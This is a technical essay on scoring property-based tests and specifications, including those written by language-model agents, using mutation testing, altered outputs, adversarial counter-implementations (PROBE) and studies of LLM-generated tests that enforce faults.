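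In Etna, a surviving mutant always means that the generator failed. A generator solves a task if it finds the bug within 60 seconds in each of ten trials. For the binary search tree, generating arbitrary trees and discarding the invalid ones is enough to find all of Hughes's bugs. This works less well for red-black trees, because their extra rules about node colours mean that far fewer random trees are valid. A tester who scored properties of red-black trees with such a generator could easily blame the properties for missing faults that the inputs never triggered.

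Etna forms tasks only from mutants that violate at least one existing property. This selection makes it good for comparing generators but unsuitable for judging whether a specification is complete. Amaral and colleagues look for the mutants that Etna excludes, because a mutant that violates no existing property may reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

Hand-made mutants also depend on the judgement of their author, who may favour bugs that her own properties would catch. Old bug reports depend less on that judgement, and Keles notes that experts typically draw on bugs that developers have already fixed. His tool, Marauder, also lets testers import mutants from an automatic tool for Rust and keep the useful ones. That seems a sensible compromise for agent-written properties too, provided the person choosing the mutants hasn't yet seen the tests.

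### A result in favour of type checks

The ranking in the dedupe table seems to conflict with the largest study of this kind. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) collected 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis, defined 12 categories of property-based test, and ran mutation testing on the test suites of 40 projects. On average, a property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test. Tests that look for exceptions, check inclusion in a collection, or check types were over 19 times as effective at finding mutants as the other kinds of property-based test.

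Such tests do badly on dedupe. The bare call catches 1 of the 6 mutants, and the type check catches 2. A check that every element of the result occurs in the input also catches 2, because it accepts an empty list, an unchanged list and any reordering. Only the converse check, that every element of the input occurs in the result, catches 4.

Part of the difference may come from what "look for exceptions" covers. A test that a parser raises a `ValueError` on every malformed input kills any mutant that skips the validation on inputs the test generates, or that raises the wrong exception. A no-crash test, which only checks that the parser runs without crashing, checks much less. If the category consists mainly of the first kind, its success is not evidence for no-crash tests.

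That wouldn't explain the success of type checks. Mutants often crash or return `None`, and a type check catches both, but crashes can't account for a factor of 19 on their own. A round-trip test of the same function on the same inputs would also fail on every mutant that crashed, and on many others.

A more likely explanation is that the tests run different amounts of code. Suppose one test passes random documents to a program's main entry point and checks the type of the result. If it runs code containing 2,000 mutants and kills a tenth of them, it kills 200. A perfect specification of a small helper with ten mutants can kill only those ten. The type check kills 20 times as many mutants, even though it misses 90% of those in the code it runs and the specification misses none. Developers may well write type checks for large, complicated functions whose exact output is hard to predict, and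 save exact properties for small ones.

The labels could also contribute, because Ravi and Coblenz categorized tests with a static analysis that looks at one function at a time. If a test checks a type itself and calls a helper that makes a stricter comparison, such an analysis can detect only the type check. With 40 projects, a few tests that run most of a large program could also dominate an average.

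Comparing different assertions on the same function and inputs would show how much the assertions contribute to the kills, as would rerunning each test without its assertions. If the type checks kept nearly all of their kills without their assertions, those kills would be due to the inputs and the code they reached. Until someone does this, the result is a good reason to run generated inputs through large parts of a program, but not to replace an exact property with a type check.

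The same caution applies to the comparison with unit tests. A property-based test runs the code on many inputs and a typical unit test on only one, so the property-based test should have some advantage per test even if both have equally good assertions.

### How many inputs a score needs

Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs and found that 76% of the mutants they detected were caught within the first 20. A tester could therefore use less compute by running each mutant on only 20 inputs, and would still catch about three quarters of the mutants that a longer run would.

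The missing quarter matters more than its size suggests. If a mutant fails on a fraction p of inputs, and the inputs are independent, the chance of catching it within n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Hypothesis doesn't draw its inputs quite independently, so the figures are approximate:

| Share of inputs that expose the mutant | Caught within 20 inputs | Caught within 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | almost always |
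| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

A short run therefore finds mostly the mutants that are easy to find, including those that crash on nearly every input. The mutants that are harder to find are the most useful for telling a careful generator from a careless one. The 76% is also a share of detected mutants, so it doesn't show how many faults the tests missed at any number of inputs.

Since the inputs are random, the score can change from one run to the next. A mutant with a 63% chance of being killed within 100 inputs will survive more than a third of 100-input runs. If two agents' properties differ by one or two kills, the tester should repeat the run with different random seeds before concluding that one is stronger.

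Using Rust versions of three Etna workloads, Keles found that recompiling the program for each mutant could take far longer than testing it. Compiling all the mutants into one program and switching between them at run time cut the total time for 31 mutants from 146 seconds to 103. Python has no comparable compilation step, so the number of inputs and the speed of the function matter more there.

### What a full score depends on

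A property can kill every mutant in a set and still be wrong about much of the code's behaviour. Suppose an agent sees that "no duplicates and same elements" misses only the reversed mutant, and adds one line:

```python
    assert ys[:1] == xs[:1]
```

The new test requires the first element of the result to be the first element of the input. The reversed mutant turns [0, 1] into [1, 0], so the test kills it and scores 6/6, the same as the full specification. But the test accepts any order after the first element, such as [3, 2, 1] for the input [3, 1, 3, 2].

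A seventh mutant, which changes `out.append(x)` to `out.insert(1, x)`, exposes the gap. It makes dedupe keep the first element in place and reverse the rest, which gives that same wrong answer. The agent's test misses this mutant and drops to 6/7, while the full specification scores 7/7. A full score shows only that the property caught every chosen mutant, so it is stronger evidence when the mutants are numerous and varied and the property's author hasn't seen them.

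Zhang and Zhai use two methods to vary the mutants. They apply the rules of standard mutation tools, and they have a language model write a faulty replacement for a blanked-out line, such as a condition or a method call. The final benchmark has about 27 mutants per Python method and 22 per Java method. A set of postconditions counts as complete if it holds on the original code and kills every mutant.

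They describe this as a practical stand-in for completeness, and the way they produced their reference postconditions justifies the caution. A language model drafted the postconditions after being given the list of mutants, and two experts revised any set that failed to kill one. They excluded mutants that the available tests couldn't expose or that would have needed specification features the frameworks lacked. The reference sets were therefore certain to kill all the remaining mutants, so their doing so isn't evidence that they would catch other faults. The models under evaluation didn't see the mutants, so their scores are more informative.

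GPT-5 had the highest completeness scores, but at most 17% of its Python sets and 43% of its Java sets were complete. For most of the five models, fewer than half of the sets that held on the original code killed every mutant. These figures look worse than ordinary mutation scores would because a set must kill every mutant to count. If a set had a 95% chance of killing each of 27 mutants independently, it would kill all of them only 25% of the time. The evaluation also used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The difference between holding on correct code and rejecting faulty code is the more lasting result, because a postcondition that checks almost nothing easily holds on correct code.

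Even a large set of mutants leaves out some kinds of mistake. Mutation analysis assumes that programmers mostly make small slips, and that tests good at catching simple faults will catch most complicated ones. Bartocci and colleagues cite studies in which mutation results predicted how tests would perform on the vast majority of high-priority real bugs, but they acknowledge that not every bug is linked to a mutant.

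A misread requirement is a likely exception. A dedupe function that wrongly keeps last occurrences may differ from the correct version by much more than one small edit. If the faulty version is the one being mutated, every mutant is a small departure from the wrong behaviour. A test of the full specification fails on the unmodified code and never gets a score, whereas a test that copies the wrong loop passes and then kills the mutants.

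## Scoring a property by wrong outputs and wrong implementations

Making small edits to the code is an indirect way to produce wrong outputs. A tester can instead alter a correct output and check whether the property rejects it, or have a language model write a wrong program that satisfies the property. Both methods expose properties that check almost nothing, but a property that contains a pasted copy of the correct loop gets a full score under either. When outputs are altered, `dedupe(xs) == dedupe(xs)` can score anywhere from zero to full, depending on which of its two calls returns the altered output.

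### Breaking one documented requirement at a time

The 2023 version of *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* scored properties with ordinary code mutants. The researchers counted a mutant as killed only when an assertion failed, not when the test crashed. Ten tests that GPT-4 wrote for Python's `timedelta` class killed 69% of the mutants on average.

In a 2024 revision, they switched to property mutants. A property mutant calls the original function f and alters the result so that it breaks one property stated in the documentation:

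f′(x) = mut(f(x))

Dedupe's docstring contains three requirements, so it needs at least three property mutants:

```python
def drops_first(xs):        # breaks "each distinct element"
    return dedupe(xs)[1:]

def repeats_last(xs):       # breaks "once"
    ys = dedupe(xs)
    return ys + ys[-1:]

def reverses(xs):           # breaks "in order of first occurrence"
    return dedupe(xs)[::-1]
```

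The tester replaces dedupe with a mutant and checks whether the test fails. The property mutation score is the share of these mutants that the test kills. A test for "no duplicates and same elements" kills the first two and misses `reverses`, so it scores 2/3. Each mutant corresponds to a phrase in the docstring, so the survivor also shows which requirement the test leaves out. A surviving code mutant shows this less directly, since someone has to work out what the edited line was for.

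A kill is harder to interpret when a mutant breaks two requirements. NumPy's `cumsum` returns running totals, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 3, 6]. According to its documentation, the result has the same size as the input, and for whole numbers its last element equals the sum. Dropping the last total breaks both requirements, because the result becomes [1, 3], which is too short and ends in 3 instead of 6. A test that checks only the sum would kill this mutant and wrongly get credit for checking the size. Repeating the last total, which gives [1, 3, 6, 6], breaks only the size requirement.

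GPT-4 identified the documented properties and wrote the mutants, and it was also one of the three models that wrote the tests. If it missed a requirement in the documentation, there was no mutant for it, and GPT-4's tests may well have missed it too. The tests killed 40–80% of the property mutants, and the best approach, which used GPT-4, covered about 21% of the documented properties. These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models are more than two years old.

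### Two scores from recorded outputs

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) scores formal specifications of Java methods without using the methods themselves. Each specification consists of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the result. The scoring starts with test cases that each pair a valid input with the correct output. A program then alters each output in up to five ways that depend on its type, for example by changing a number slightly or by inserting or deleting an array element.

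This gives two scores for a postcondition:

post-correctness = correct outputs accepted ÷ correct outputs

post-completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs

Correctness estimates a postcondition's validity, and completeness estimates its strength. The postcondition "true" accepts everything, so it scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.0 for completeness. "False" rejects everything and gets the opposite scores. Neither score is therefore very informative without the other.

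A verifier does the checking, and the method itself never runs. Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with two assignments, one that sets the input x to a recorded value i and one that sets the result y to an output o. The verifier then tries to prove that the postcondition φ holds:

{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}

If the verifier can't decide, Spec-Harness leaves that check out of the score.

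The same calculation works for dedupe. The next table applies five alterations to each of two cases. The alterations are illustrative and may not match those Spec-Harness would use.

| Alteration | Input [3, 1, 3, 2] | Input [5, 5] |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct output) | [3, 1, 2] | [5] |
| Delete the first element | [1, 2] | [] |
| Delete the last element | [3, 1] | [] |
| Repeat the last element | [3, 1, 2, 2] | [5, 5] |
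| Add 1 to the first element | [4, 1, 2] | [6] |
| Reverse | [2, 1, 3] | [5] |

For the input [5, 5], both deletions give the same list and reversing changes nothing, so only three wrong outputs remain. With the five for the other input, the total is eight.

"No duplicates" rejects [3, 1, 2, 2] and [5, 5], so its completeness is 2/8, or 0.25. "Same elements as the input" rejects [1, 2], [3, 1], [4, 1, 2], [] and [6], so its completeness is 5/8, or about 0.63. Both properties accept the two correct outputs.

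| Postcondition | Post-correctness | Post-completeness |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2/2 | 0/8 |
| No duplicates | 2/2 | 2/8 |
| Same elements as the input | 2/2 | 5/8 |
| No duplicates and same elements | 2/2 | 7/8 |
| Full specification | 2/2 | 8/8 |

Both scores depend on the chosen cases and alterations. "The output is shorter than the input" is invalid, but it accepts both correct outputs here and scores 2/2 for correctness. Adding the case [1], whose correct output is the same length as the input, would lower that to 2/3. If the alterations had not included reversing the output, "no duplicates and same elements" would have rejected all seven remaining outputs and looked like a full specification, even though it ignores order.

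One advantage of altering outputs over mutating code is that the result doesn't depend on the input generator. An altered output is already wrong for its input, so if the postcondition accepts it, the postcondition is at fault.

### What passes a verifier

Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that a verifier had already accepted as consistent with the code. They used five cases for each specification, which gave at most 25 altered outputs. Of the specifications, 65.2% scored at least 0.75 for correctness, 40.1% for completeness and 35.6% for both. Nearly a fifth (18.9%) accepted every correct output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.

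Another 25.7% had no postcondition at all or came with a changed version of the program. The researchers scored these zero on every measure, which is harsher than applying the formula, because the formula would treat a missing postcondition as "true". In one extreme configuration, a model returned 255 programs with no annotations, and the verifier accepted them all.

Two older tools that don't use language models failed in ways similar to some tests described earlier. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions and removes those that the verifier can refute. The verifier can't refute a precondition, so contradictory preconditions remain. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input. Such a specification is like a property test with `assume(False)`, except that Hypothesis would have reported an error for the test. Spec-Harness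 detected these specifications by scoring preconditions separately.

Daikon instead summarises the executions it has observed. For a method that returns the absolute value, a typical postcondition was that if the input is one of three observed numbers, the result is one of three observed outputs. This postcondition takes its expected values entirely from the code, but it scores badly because its condition doesn't apply to any other input, so every altered output for those inputs passes.

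In a comparison on 55 specifications, post-completeness matched human ratings of completeness less closely than an existing score based on mutating the code. The rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means identical order, was 0.45 for post-completeness and 0.72 for the code-mutation score. However, only 27% of the code mutants that counted as detected had violated a postcondition. For the rest, the verifier had run out of time or failed to prove something else about the mutated code, so the code-mutation score often couldn't show which requirement was missing.

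### Which calls return the wrong answer

A self-referential property can make this kind of scoring misleading. Suppose someone adapts the method to Python by recording dedupe's output as `ys`, altering it, and evaluating the property `ys == dedupe(xs)`. The function itself is unchanged, so the right-hand side returns [3, 1, 2] for the input [3, 1, 3, 2], and the property rejects [1, 2], [3, 1] and every other altered output. It scores 2/2 for correctness and 8/8 for completeness, the same as the full specification.

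But in an ordinary test run, `ys` also comes from dedupe, so the property accepts whatever dedupe returns. To measure this, the tester has to alter the result of every call. If dedupe reversed its output, for example, both sides would be [2, 1, 3] and the property would pass. With every call altered, the property's score falls to 0/8, though it could be slightly higher if some mutants crashed or behaved randomly.

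The next table applies both procedures to the eight altered outputs. In the last column, every call to dedupe gets the same alteration.

| Property | Only the recorded output altered | Every call altered |
|---|---|---|
| `ys == dedupe(xs)` | 8/8 | 0/8 |
| Idempotence, `dedupe(ys) == ys` | 2/8 | 5/8 |
| No duplicates and same elements | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Full specification | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Comparison using the shared helper `_kept` | 8/8 | 8/8 |
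| Pasted loop | 8/8 | 8/8 |

Idempotence does better when every call is wrong. If dedupe always adds 1 to the first element, the first call returns [4, 1, 2] and the second returns [5, 1, 2], so the test fails. If only the first call's output is wrong, the second call returns [4, 1, 2] unchanged, and the test passes. The last column is more realistic for both properties because a real bug in dedupe affects every call.

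A test that uses dedupe on both sides can still score well when every call is altered. `test_step`, which relates the result for a list to the result for the same list with one more element, rejects all five alterations. For example, if dedupe repeats the last element of its result, it returns [0, 0] for [0], but the rule requires [0].

The published methods differ in which calls they replace. What follows is an inference from their procedures, not an experimental result.

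For property mutants, the researchers replace the test's call to the function with the mutant. This substitution is unambiguous if the test calls the function once and stores the result. If the test calls it twice, the score depends on whether both calls are replaced. With only one replaced, `dedupe(xs) == dedupe(xs)` would kill every property mutant. The mutant also calls the original function, so the original has to stay available under some name, and a test that called it another way would get the right answer.

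Spec-Harness avoids the problem differently. A formal postcondition can sometimes mention the method it describes, as in "the result equals `dedupe(xs)`". But verifiers normally reason about a call using the called method's specification, which here is the postcondition itself. The verifier would have no way to work out `dedupe([3, 1, 3, 2])`, so it probably couldn't prove or refute the checks. Spec-Harness would then drop them, and the postcondition would get no score instead of a perfect one. A Python adaptation that runs the real function would lose this protection.

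Li and colleagues' system, PROBE, writes complete wrong programs, and they run the test with one of these replacing the whole function. If the target is a method, they patch the replacement onto its class so that every call through the class reaches it. A tautological property passes on any deterministic replacement, which shows that it is weak.

None of this helps with the last two rows of the table. The helper `_kept` and the pasted loop still give the right answer when `dedupe` is wrong, so these tests reject every wrong output. Similarly, Misu and colleagues acknowledge that altered outputs can't expose a postcondition that merely lists all the results for a small domain.

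Anyone who builds such a scorer can easily check for the trap by scoring `f(x) == f(x)` first. If the score isn't close to zero, the scorer is leaving some calls intact.

### Wrong programs that pass the test

PROBE combines several agents that use the same language model. It first reads the function's error checks to find which inputs are valid. For example, Python's `covariance` raises an error unless it gets two lists of equal length with at least two elements, so the test should generate only such lists. A planning agent then looks for related functions, such as an encoder and its decoder, and proposes a property with evidence for it.

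One agent writes the test and another, called the Validator, attacks it:

1. The writing agent turns the property into a Hypothesis test, and PROBE runs it on the real code.
2. If the test fails, the Validator decides whether the fault is in the test's code, in the property or in the library. A library fault leads to a bug report. Otherwise, PROBE repairs the test or replaces the property, with a limit of three retries.
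3. If the test passes, the Validator writes a counter-implementation, a plausible program that is wrong but that it expects to pass.
4. PROBE runs the test on the counter-implementation. If it passes, the planner proposes a stricter property that would reject this program, and the writing agent produces a new test.

Li and colleagues base this on the idea that writing a complete specification means thinking of every requirement at once, whereas a single wrong program is enough to expose a weak one. The wrong program also gives the writing agent something concrete to respond to, which should be more useful than telling it to write a stronger property.

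For dedupe, three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Requirements in the test | Counter-implementation that passes | Requirement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No longer than the input | Always returns [] | Same elements as the input |
| 2 | The above, and same elements | Returns xs unchanged | No duplicates |
| 3 | The above, and no duplicates | Returns the right elements in reverse order | Order of first occurrence |

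The test is now a full specification, but only because the Validator found a good attack each time. In the published algorithm, PROBE stops when the Validator offers no counter-implementation, when the test catches the one it offers, or after three successful attacks, so a single poor attack ends the process. If the Validator had written a program that drops the last element in round 2, "same elements" would have rejected it, and PROBE would have returned a test that accepts a dedupe that does nothing.

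The third stopping condition is also flawed because, after three successful attacks, PROBE checks that the newest test passes on the real code and returns it without attacking it again. A tester with spare compute could require several failed attacks in a row before accepting a property. The Validator's prompt does allow it to propose several programs with different kinds of fault, which would make one round more demanding than the algorithm suggests.

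An example from the paper shows how much a strengthened property can still accept. The function `mark_ends` attaches a "first" flag and a "last" flag to each item in a sequence. Li and colleagues inserted a bug that marked every item as last. A test written by an unaided language model checked that the first item was marked as first and that the length was right, and it missed the bug. PROBE's test caught the bug by requiring that exactly two flags be set in total.

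But PROBE's test, as printed, also accepts a version that swaps the two flags, putting "last" on the first item and "first" on the last item. The other model's test would reject that version. Both tests are needed to rule out the two faults, and a Validator that had tried the swap would have exposed the gap.

### How PROBE performed

Li and colleagues had each tool write property-based tests for 256 functions from four Python packages. They scored the tests with mutants generated by mutmut, and PROBE had no access to these mutants. The main comparison covers the 82 functions, with 695 mutants, for which every tool produced a test that passed on the original code. The table gives the results for three language models on their own and with PROBE, and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The costs are totals for each tool.

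| Tool | Mutants killed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80b alone | 68.20% | $12.23 |
| Qwen3-80b with PROBE | 77.99% | $35.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 72.23% | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with PROBE | 77.27% | $6.07 |
| GPT-5 alone | 70.50% | $18.89 |
| GPT-5 with PROBE | 76.69% | $86.10 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 70.79% | $53.57 |

PROBE raised all three models' scores by 5 to 10 percentage points. Their final scores were within 1.3 points of each other, although Qwen had been the weakest on its own. Giving the models related code from the same project, without PROBE's other steps, helped much less: their scores were between 70.65% and 73.09%.

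Restricting the comparison to 82 functions is fair to tools that failed on different functions, but it hides how often they failed. Claude Code produced a passing test for about 98% of the 256 functions, and PROBE with Qwen for about 76%. PROBE with Qwen had the best score in the main comparison, but over all the functions each tool could handle, it killed 1,366 mutants and Claude Code killed 1,521. PROBE with GPT-5 covered 91% of the functions and killed 1,668.

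When the researchers removed the attacks, scores on the functions for which every version produced a passing test fell by 10.1 points with DeepSeek, 11.6 with Qwen and 7.5 with GPT-5. Removing the search for related functions lowered scores by 4.2 to 6.8 points, so the attacks seem to matter more than the extra context.

The size of this effect is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, removing the attacks also removes the extra rounds of revision, and a model told just to strengthen its test three times might recover part of the loss. Second, the Validator's prompt suggests off-by-one errors, wrong operators and missing negations, which are much like the changes mutation tools make. Tests that survive these attacks should therefore do well on such mutants, but they may not have the same advantage on a bug that comes from misreading a requirement.

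### Are cautious properties weak?

Three PhD students also judged 20 randomly chosen tests from each of four tools. A test counted as valid only if it ran and everything it asserted was correct. All 20 tests from Claude Code were valid, compared with 19 from PROBE, 14 from GPT-5 with related code and 13 from DeepSeek alone. All three students agreed on 73 of the 80 tests.

Claude Code had the best validity in the sample but killed fewer mutants than PROBE. Li and colleagues suggest a trade-off, in which general-purpose models write properties that are correct but too general to detect subtle faults. This is plausible, since a property that asserts little is less likely to be wrong.

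The samples are too small to show a trade-off, though. The 95% interval for the true validity rate is 83% to 100% when 20 out of 20 tests are valid, and 75% to almost 100% when 19 are. PROBE's tests could be as valid as Claude Code's or considerably less valid. The other two tools don't fit the pattern either. DeepSeek on its own had the lowest validity of the four and killed only slightly more mutants than Claude Code.

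Claude Code's score may also have other causes. The researchers limited how long it could work, and they say its result isn't an upper limit on what it can do. They modelled its prompt on Agentic-PBT's, which lets the agent leave out some valid inputs. If Claude Code followed similar advice, some mutants may have survived because of narrow generators rather than weak assertions.

PROBE also found real bugs. The researchers ran it with a smaller Qwen model on selected functions from 21 projects and reported 56 problems after checking them by hand. Developers confirmed 45. One of them is in the `cryptography` library, which couldn't read back a certificate name it had written to text when one field was a single space.

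The bug count is limited evidence for the attacks because PROBE reports a bug as soon as it attributes a failure to the library, which can happen on the first run, before any counter-implementation exists. People also selected the reports that the 45 bugs came from, so 45 out of 56 doesn't measure the accuracy of PROBE's unfiltered output.

### Who decides what is wrong

Every method in this group needs a way to decide that an output or program is wrong, and the choice affects both the resources required and the risk of error.

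| Method | What it alters | What decides that the result is wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property mutants | The function's output | A language model that reads the documentation | One test run per mutant, after a model has written the mutants |
| Spec-Harness | A recorded output | A fixed rule, that any altered output is wrong | Up to 30 proofs for five cases |
| PROBE | The whole function | A language model that reads the test, code and documentation | Several model calls and test runs per function |

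PROBE is the only one of the three that improves the property as it goes, which makes it more expensive. It cost about three times as much as Qwen alone, five times as much as GPT-5 alone and fifteen times as much as DeepSeek alone. DeepSeek is so cheap that PROBE with DeepSeek still cost a ninth as much as Claude Code.

Spec-Harness scores properties without a language model, so repeated runs should give nearly the same result. But its rule is wrong whenever the documentation allows more than one answer. If dedupe's docstring permitted any order, the best possible property would lose a point for accepting [2, 1, 3], just as it does when the tester mutates the code.

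When Misu and colleagues gave coding agents access to the scores, the agents wrote stronger specifications, but fewer passed the verifier. With Claude Code on one benchmark, the share that passed the verifier and reached 0.75 on both scores rose from 52% to 62%, while the share that passed the verifier at all fell from 86% to 74%. The researchers attribute the fall to stronger postconditions being harder to prove within ten tool calls, so it isn't clear evidence that the agents had started writing postconditions that were too strict.

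PROBE's one invalid test in the sample was too strict. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has an internal function `compare(a, b, x)` for calculating limits. According to its docstring, it returns "<" if a < b, "=" if a == b and ">" if a > b. PROBE inferred that comparing a lower power of x with a higher one should always return "<". But the function compares broad classes of growth, and all positive powers of x belong to the same class, so "=" is the right answer for x² and x³. The docstring supported PROBE's reading, and only someone who knew the algorithm would have seen the mistake.

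That test at least failed on the real code, so there was something to investigate. A property can also be too strict and still pass. Suppose again that dedupe's docstring allows any order, while the code happens to keep first occurrences in order. The Validator writes a version that reverses the result and labels it wrong because its output differs from the code's. The planner adds a requirement about order, the new test passes on the original code, and PROBE returns it. The test will fail if someone later makes a harmless change to the order.

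PROBE guards against this by requiring the planner to cite evidence for every property. Its prompts allow documentation, related functions and mathematical conventions as evidence, but also the code itself. When the planner strengthens a property, it can also cite the counter-implementation. In the dedupe example, it could therefore justify the requirement about order without any support from the docstring. Allowing only documentation, mathematics and the behaviour of callers as evidence when strengthening properties would close that gap, but PROBE would then have to leave some real loopholes open in poorly documented code.

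The documentation can also be wrong. Developers resolved five of the bugs they confirmed for Li and colleagues by correcting the documentation, and left the code unchanged to avoid breaking programs that relied on it.

PROBE could in principle catch a mistake that the test copied from the code. Suppose dedupe wrongly keeps last occurrences and the test contains the same loop. The faulty dedupe is a wrong program that passes the test, so the Validator could submit it unchanged as the counter-implementation. The planner would then add the ordering requirement from the docstring, the new test would fail on the real code, and PROBE would report a bug. But PROBE prompts the Validator for minimally modified versions of the function that are wrong, which presumes that the original function is right. Almost any small change to the faulty loop would make the copied test fail, so PROBE would judge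 the test strong and return it.

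## Telling a copied implementation from an independent specification

Mutation testing has the same weakness as PROBE, because it treats the code it mutates as correct. Distinguishing a copy of faulty code from a specification requires evidence from outside the code, such as its documentation or a second implementation, and that evidence can contain the same mistake.

### How a wrong loop gets full marks

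Suppose an agent writes dedupe and puts each new element at the front of the result:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    """Return each distinct element of xs once,
    in order of first occurrence."""
    seen = set()
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            out.insert(0, x)      # should be out.append(x)
    return out
```

For [3, 1, 3, 2], this returns [2, 1, 3] instead of [3, 1, 2]. The agent then pastes the loop, including the faulty line, into a test and asserts that the two results agree. The table shows the results of this test and two others on the shipped code and seven mutants of it.

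| Change to the shipped code | Result for [3, 1, 3, 2] | Pasted loop | Full specification | No duplicates and same elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [2, 1, 3] | passes | fails | passes |
| `return None` | None | fails | fails | fails |
| `if x in seen` | [] | fails | fails | fails |
| No `seen.add(x)` | [2, 3, 1, 3] | fails | fails | fails |
| `return out[1:]` | [1, 3] | fails | fails | fails |
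| `seen = None` | TypeError | fails | fails | fails |
| `out.append(x)` | [3, 1, 2] | fails | passes | passes |
| `if x not in out` | [2, 1, 3] | passes | fails | passes |

The last mutant is equivalent to the shipped code, so it doesn't count. The pasted loop kills the other six and scores 6/6. One of those six, the `append` mutant, is the correct program, so rejecting the fix raises the test's score.

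Of the eight programs, the full specification accepts only the correct one. But it fails on the shipped code, so a tool that requires a passing baseline discards the specification before running any mutants. Without that rule, a tool that simply counted failures would still rank the specification below the copy, because it fails on only five of the six mutants.

The property "no duplicates and same elements" also scores 5/6, losing a point because it accepts the correct program. An agent told to kill that surviving program could do so only by making the property invalid.

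Adding more mutants wouldn't help either, because the pasted loop rejects any program that behaves differently from the shipped code on the inputs drawn, including every correct program.

### Tests that enforce a fault

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026) contains the closest measurement of this problem. It covers unit tests, so its percentages don't apply to properties, but a property can preserve a fault in the same way.

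The researchers took 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They treated the merged code as correct and mutated the functions that each pull request had changed. They kept a mutant only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model could write a test that caught it within eight attempts.

For each remaining fault, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff. The model wrote a test of the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed on the faulty code. The researchers then ran the test on both the faulty and the correct code.

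| Outcome | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault: passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault: fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The percentages are shares of pairs, each consisting of one fault and the test written for it. Of the tests that behaved differently on the two versions, 78–87% required the faulty behaviour.

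Between 37% and 57% of the enforcing tests, depending on the project, expected the code to raise an exception, compared with 3–9% of the revealing tests. Most revealing tests checked exact values, types or shapes. In one SciPy example, the mutation inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test asserts that it does. With exception tests excluded, there were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as many enforcing tests as revealing ones.

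The table includes the revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed on the faulty code after the last turn. Existing generators would have discarded them, just as a baseline rule discards the full specification of dedupe.

When the researchers carried the faults and enforcing tests forward through later pull requests, 83–91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. Each project's own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy pairs, but in only 6% of the Qiskit pairs and 8% of the pandas pairs.

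The study used artificial faults and a single, fairly small model. Its design also can't separate copying from the pressure to make the test pass, because the model kept revising until the test passed.

### Hiding the code from the test's author

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) removed that pressure by letting models revise a test only to make it compile. They first had five models write solutions to short programming tasks. For each task, they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests, excluding any that failed more than half. The models then wrote unit tests from the task description, the faulty code, or both. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

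All five models detected the most faults when given only the description. Adding the code lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, and replacing the description with the code lowered it by 15.1 points. When the models had the code, adding the description therefore raised detection by only 1.9 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant for any model.

This suggests that telling the agent to follow the documentation may not be enough if it can still see the source. The experiment didn't test that instruction, but asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests afterwards didn't make up for seeing the code. Detection also fell from about 25% to 14% when a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as its faulty code instead of a fresh one. The software that runs the agent probably has to enforce this separation, because the agents in the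 Zstd trial almost never started a fresh context when told to.

The gain seems to come from better expected values. Tests written from the description alone caught more faults than the others, even though they didn't cover more lines of code and often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. On one benchmark, the researchers deliberately made the descriptions vaguer, and tests written from these still beat tests written from the full description plus code by 10.6 to 14.0 points.

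The tests still missed about three quarters of the faults. Every program in the experiment was faulty, so it could measure only the harm of seeing the code, not the benefits. A tester can learn from the code which inputs are valid and which undocumented behaviour other functions rely on. Naziri and colleagues compared a tool that sees only documentation with one that also reads the source, but their samples were too small to show which tool's test failures were more often real faults.

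The tester also depends on what the documentation contains. If dedupe's docstring said only "remove duplicates", hiding the code would keep the tester from copying the implementation but leave the order untested. Even a stated requirement can be left out of the properties. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), which studied older models, reports that 9–13% of constraints were missing from the properties it extracted.

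Names can supply some of the missing intent. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis tested models on 24 Java projects in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024). The models, which are now old, mostly reproduced what the code did, but performed up to 15.4% better when the tests used developers' names instead of machine-generated ones.

### Asking for a citation

Another remedy is to make the agent quote a passage of documentation for every property. A reviewer can then compare the quotation with the assertion and spot properties that no document supports. But the agent could accurately quote "in order of first occurrence" above the pasted loop, and the test would still require the opposite order.

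Agentic-PBT's check that a property is really claimed in the code wouldn't help here. The agent makes this check when it judges a failure, and the test with the pasted loop doesn't fail on the faulty dedupe.

Requiring a worked example along with the quotation would be safer. From the docstring, a tester can work out that [3, 1, 3, 2] should give [3, 1, 2], and check that the property accepts this output before running the function. The pasted loop returns [2, 1, 3], so the property rejects [3, 1, 2]. The correctness score that Misu and colleagues use for formal specifications would also catch the copy, provided the recorded outputs didn't come from the shipped code.

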